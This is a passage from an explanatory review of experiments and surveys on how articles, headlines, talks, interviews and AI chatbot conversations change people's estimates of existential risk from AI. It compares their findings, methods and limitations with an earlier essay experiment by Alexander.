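Alexander's participants read his blog and almost all knew of the debate about AI risk, so his results are a poor guide to how people new to the subject or to him would react. Since 2022, other researchers have tried headlines, articles, videos, a public talk and conversations on paid survey participants, members of the public and people who build AI for a living. None of these tests used the 2016 essays, and few included his main question, so comparisons with his half-point rise are rough.

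### Experiments with a comparison group

The largest controlled test used only headlines with short lead texts. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others saw headlines about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so style varied little between the groups' texts.

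People who saw the existential headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Those differences are 7% and 6% of the scale's range, slightly more than the effect of Alexander's essays. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was only about 3% of the range and was not significant after a correction for the number of tests. Five headlines may therefore have changed the views of ordinary survey participants about as much as a long essay changed those of Alexander's well-informed readers. But the question was whether AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a disaster, and a person can think AI capable of one without worrying about it.

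Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI does now, and they found no consistent evidence that it does. In the second experiment, the existential headlines seemed to make present harms look less serious, but the effect fell just short of significance after correction and did not appear in the third experiment. Participants considered present harms much more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

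Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, tested whole articles on 1,200 Americans. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused on the risks, another on promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The article about risks raised perceived risk the most, and the one about efforts to reduce them raised it the least. Among readers of the article about risks, 9% gave existential risk the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

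The ranking changed on questions about policy. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, with no significant difference between them. The hopeful article was slightly ahead, probably in part because its readers found it more credible and were more confident that regulation would work. The fearful article increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. A concern score might therefore understate how effective an essay is if it leaves readers believing that something can be done.

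A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such risks, pointed out that Johanna had only one article for each tone, so something other than the emotion could have caused the differences. Johanna admitted testing too many things without firm hypotheses. With that many outcomes, a few differences would probably appear by luck.

A casual poll in 2024 gave a much less encouraging result. In the main round, its two organisers asked roughly 500 Americans how likely advanced AI was to wipe out humanity or substantially disempower it. They showed each person one of eleven arguments and then asked again. 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

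One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. The organisers introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it only argued that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Two of the real arguments did worse than the decoy at raising estimates, and participants rated the decoy the third most compelling. The ranking means little, because only about 45 people read each argument. Much of the change in estimates may also have been noise. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more in both directions than people who typed a number, presumably because it is hard to set a slider to the same spot twice.

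In the poll's first round, by contrast, 21 of the 40 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. That round listed counterarguments under each argument, and when the organisers removed them, estimates rose on average. They concluded that the counterarguments had caused the difference. This is plausible, but they compared separate rounds and did not randomly assign who saw the counterarguments. Alexander's participants also read objections, but only ones that the essay's author had chosen and answered.

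The argument from expert opinion did worst. A commenter noticed that it gave the experts' estimate as around 5%, while the participants' average estimate before reading anything was 24%. A participant who trusted the experts would therefore have had good reason to become less worried.

### Before-and-after surveys

Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory tested ten news articles and videos on 500 American and Dutch participants, 50 for each item. Otto (2023) reports in *Paper Summary* that participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. That is five times the rise in the 2024 poll, but Georgiadis had no control group, and some of the increase could have come from asking participants the same question twice.

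A second measure shows why a control group matters. Participants listed events that might cause human extinction, and Georgiadis counted them as more aware if they ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. On average 40% did so, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. But anyone who has just watched a video about AI causing human extinction is likely to think of AI when asked for possible causes. Even in Alexander's placebo group, about half of the readers had moved up.

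Videos raised awareness more than articles did, but there were only three videos, one featuring Elon Musk, one featuring the YouTuber PewDiePie, and a CNN report on Stephen Hawking. All three Dutch-language items were articles. The difference may therefore have been due more to these particular items, or to nationality, than to video. One commenter under Otto's summary thought the CNN report had succeeded because most of it was an interview with an unusually good speaker. Another thought that longer items had done better, but nobody had checked. Georgiadis did not measure how long the effect lasted.

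The most recent test of this kind took place at Harvard on 11 March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Nate Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions at the end.

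About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
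| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The experts' drop is too small to interpret. Participants chose from seven ranges, most 15 or 20 points wide. Eight of the ten experts did not change their answers, and the other two each moving down one range would produce a drop of about 4 points.

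The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Before the event, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to give higher numbers after the talk, although the survey was anonymous. They had no control group, and one of them was the speaker whose persuasiveness they were measuring.

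Those of Alexander's readers who were less familiar with the topic also moved more than the rest, by about 0.8 points compared with 0.3. The gap was wider at Harvard, where the 46 people in the table's first two rows rose by nearly 11 points on average and the 42 in the last two rose by just over 1.

This could be partly because Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just changed their mind after hearing an hour of new arguments might well decide that they had known only a little beforehand, while someone who had heard nothing surprising would feel that they had already known a lot. The answers would then partly reflect how much people's views had changed.

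The format may also have contributed. Kestin said language models might be better able than earlier kinds of AI to understand human values, because they learn from human writing. He and Soares suggest that such points carried more weight with people who knew the field. Well-informed readers of the 2016 essays encountered no comparable opponent. Readers of a blog that had covered AI risk for years may also have meant more by "a little familiarity" than people at a public lecture did, which would leave Alexander's newcomers with less to learn.

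Familiarity had no significant relationship with people's first estimates in the Harvard study, so different starting points cannot explain the pattern there, though they may explain part of Alexander's result. Despite the tiny sample, the Harvard result is therefore slightly better evidence than Alexander's that newcomers respond more to the arguments.

### Asking people which messages they prefer

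In a 2022 pilot survey, 28 machine-learning researchers rated several introductions to AI risk by how much they liked them, how far they agreed with them and how informative they found them. They preferred technical pieces by other machine-learning researchers and disliked philosophical ones. A series of blog posts by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt came first, while essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, which people already worried about AI tend to admire, came last. The researchers often complained that the pieces were speculative, lacked empirical evidence and dwelt too much on existential risk.

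These ratings do not show which piece would change a researcher's mind. Steinhardt's series hardly discusses AI risk until the last of its four posts, and a commenter observed that an essay on an unrelated subject could have won. Another guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt and carry on as before, but would at least learn from a lower-rated talk that AI safety was a real field with arguments behind it. Readers can give a piece high marks for agreement because it contains nothing they doubt. By contrast, people found the music decoy in the 2024 poll compelling, but as an argument for something irrelevant to the question.

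Reputation may also have mattered. The researchers knew who had written each piece, and a claim that sounds insightful from a respected colleague can sound speculative from a stranger. One commenter suggested swapping the authors' names to test this. Alexander had removed the names from the essays in his experiment for much the same reason.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Jobs ranked first overall, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme among most demographic groups.

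A forced choice of this kind can only rank the 18 messages against each other, not show how moving any of them is. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about existential risk raised perceived risk, even though the participants were more concerned about present harms. Both results can be true, because people may care more about their children and their jobs and still become more worried about extinction when somebody gives them a reason.

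The study also tested only three messages per theme, so one weak message could distort a theme's score. A message about an AI therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real anymore" did so badly that it pulled down the mental health theme, which would otherwise have scored about average. The researchers also did not observe whether the messages led anyone to act. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility.

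Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the Seismic Foundation, say they aim to mobilise the public to demand regulation of AI, so they have a practical interest in which messages work. Before presenting their own test, they argue at length that messages about extinction fail. Their ranking may still be right, and campaigners have good reason to want an accurate one, but somebody with no strategy to defend should repeat the test with different messages.

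### Conversation instead of reading

In the comments under Alexander's results, a participant called sconn wondered whether a dialogue would work better than an article, because the other person could answer her particular objections. She added that people might just be hard to convince by any means.

Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in early 2022, asking what they thought of the main arguments for AI risk and discussing their replies. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Of the 30 who had said at some point that human-level AI would never arrive, nine also gave a date by which it might.

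During the interviews, 24 of the 58 people whom Gates asked (41%) said they had changed their mind about something. Gates tended not to ask those who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds. If none of the 39 people who weren't asked had done so, the share would be 25%. There was no control group, and "a lasting effect" could mean anything from a new worry to a firmer conviction that the worry was silly. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 82 of the 86 people contacted for the follow-up replied. It also found tentative evidence that the interviews had affected newcomers to AI safety more.

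*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) directly compared talking with reading, though on British political issues rather than AI risk. Some participants discussed an issue with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them, while others read a 200-word message written by the same model. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with one model and 52% more with another. The message moved people by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, and the conversation by about 10.

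The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, however, and 200 words take less than one minute to read, so the chatbots could say more. Across the experiments, chatbots that made more factual claims persuaded more people, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 points. Giving the model information about the participant, such as their opinion and the reasons for it, added less than half a point. This is some evidence against sconn's idea that people need a tailored answer, but it is not a full test, because every version of the chatbot could respond to objections as they came up.

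*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) contradicts even the modest advantage for conversation. A short written paragraph was about as persuasive as a discussion with an AI and took much less time. But the experiment, like Alexander's comparison of the four essays, may have been too small to detect a difference, so the result from nearly 77,000 participants probably deserves more weight.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, champion debaters and professional fundraisers in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first experiment, ordinary people shifted their partners' views by 4.7 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and debaters by 8.3. AI beat the debaters by another 4.6 points. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human,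 it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

No group in this experiment read an essay, so it cannot show whether dialogue persuades better than reading does. But if dialogue persuades mainly by conveying more information, a long essay should have much of the same advantage. Alexander's FAQ is about forty times as long as the written message in the 2025 experiment. A fair test would give one group a long essay and another a conversation containing the same claims, but neither team ran one.

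The gains from conversation also faded. In the 2025 research, between 36% and 42% of one model's effect remained after a month. About 60% remained in Alexander's experiment, though his figure had more problems with attrition. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their 2026 participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Nobody has followed readers of AI-risk essays for that long.

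The 2026 team also measured behaviour, as one of Alexander's commenters had recommended. They gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. People who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7 pence more. The team detected neither effect in a new donation decision four and a half months later.

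All of these people were paid to take part, whereas Alexander's participants read their essays without pay. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says it is unclear how many people would choose to have such long, dense conversations in ordinary life.
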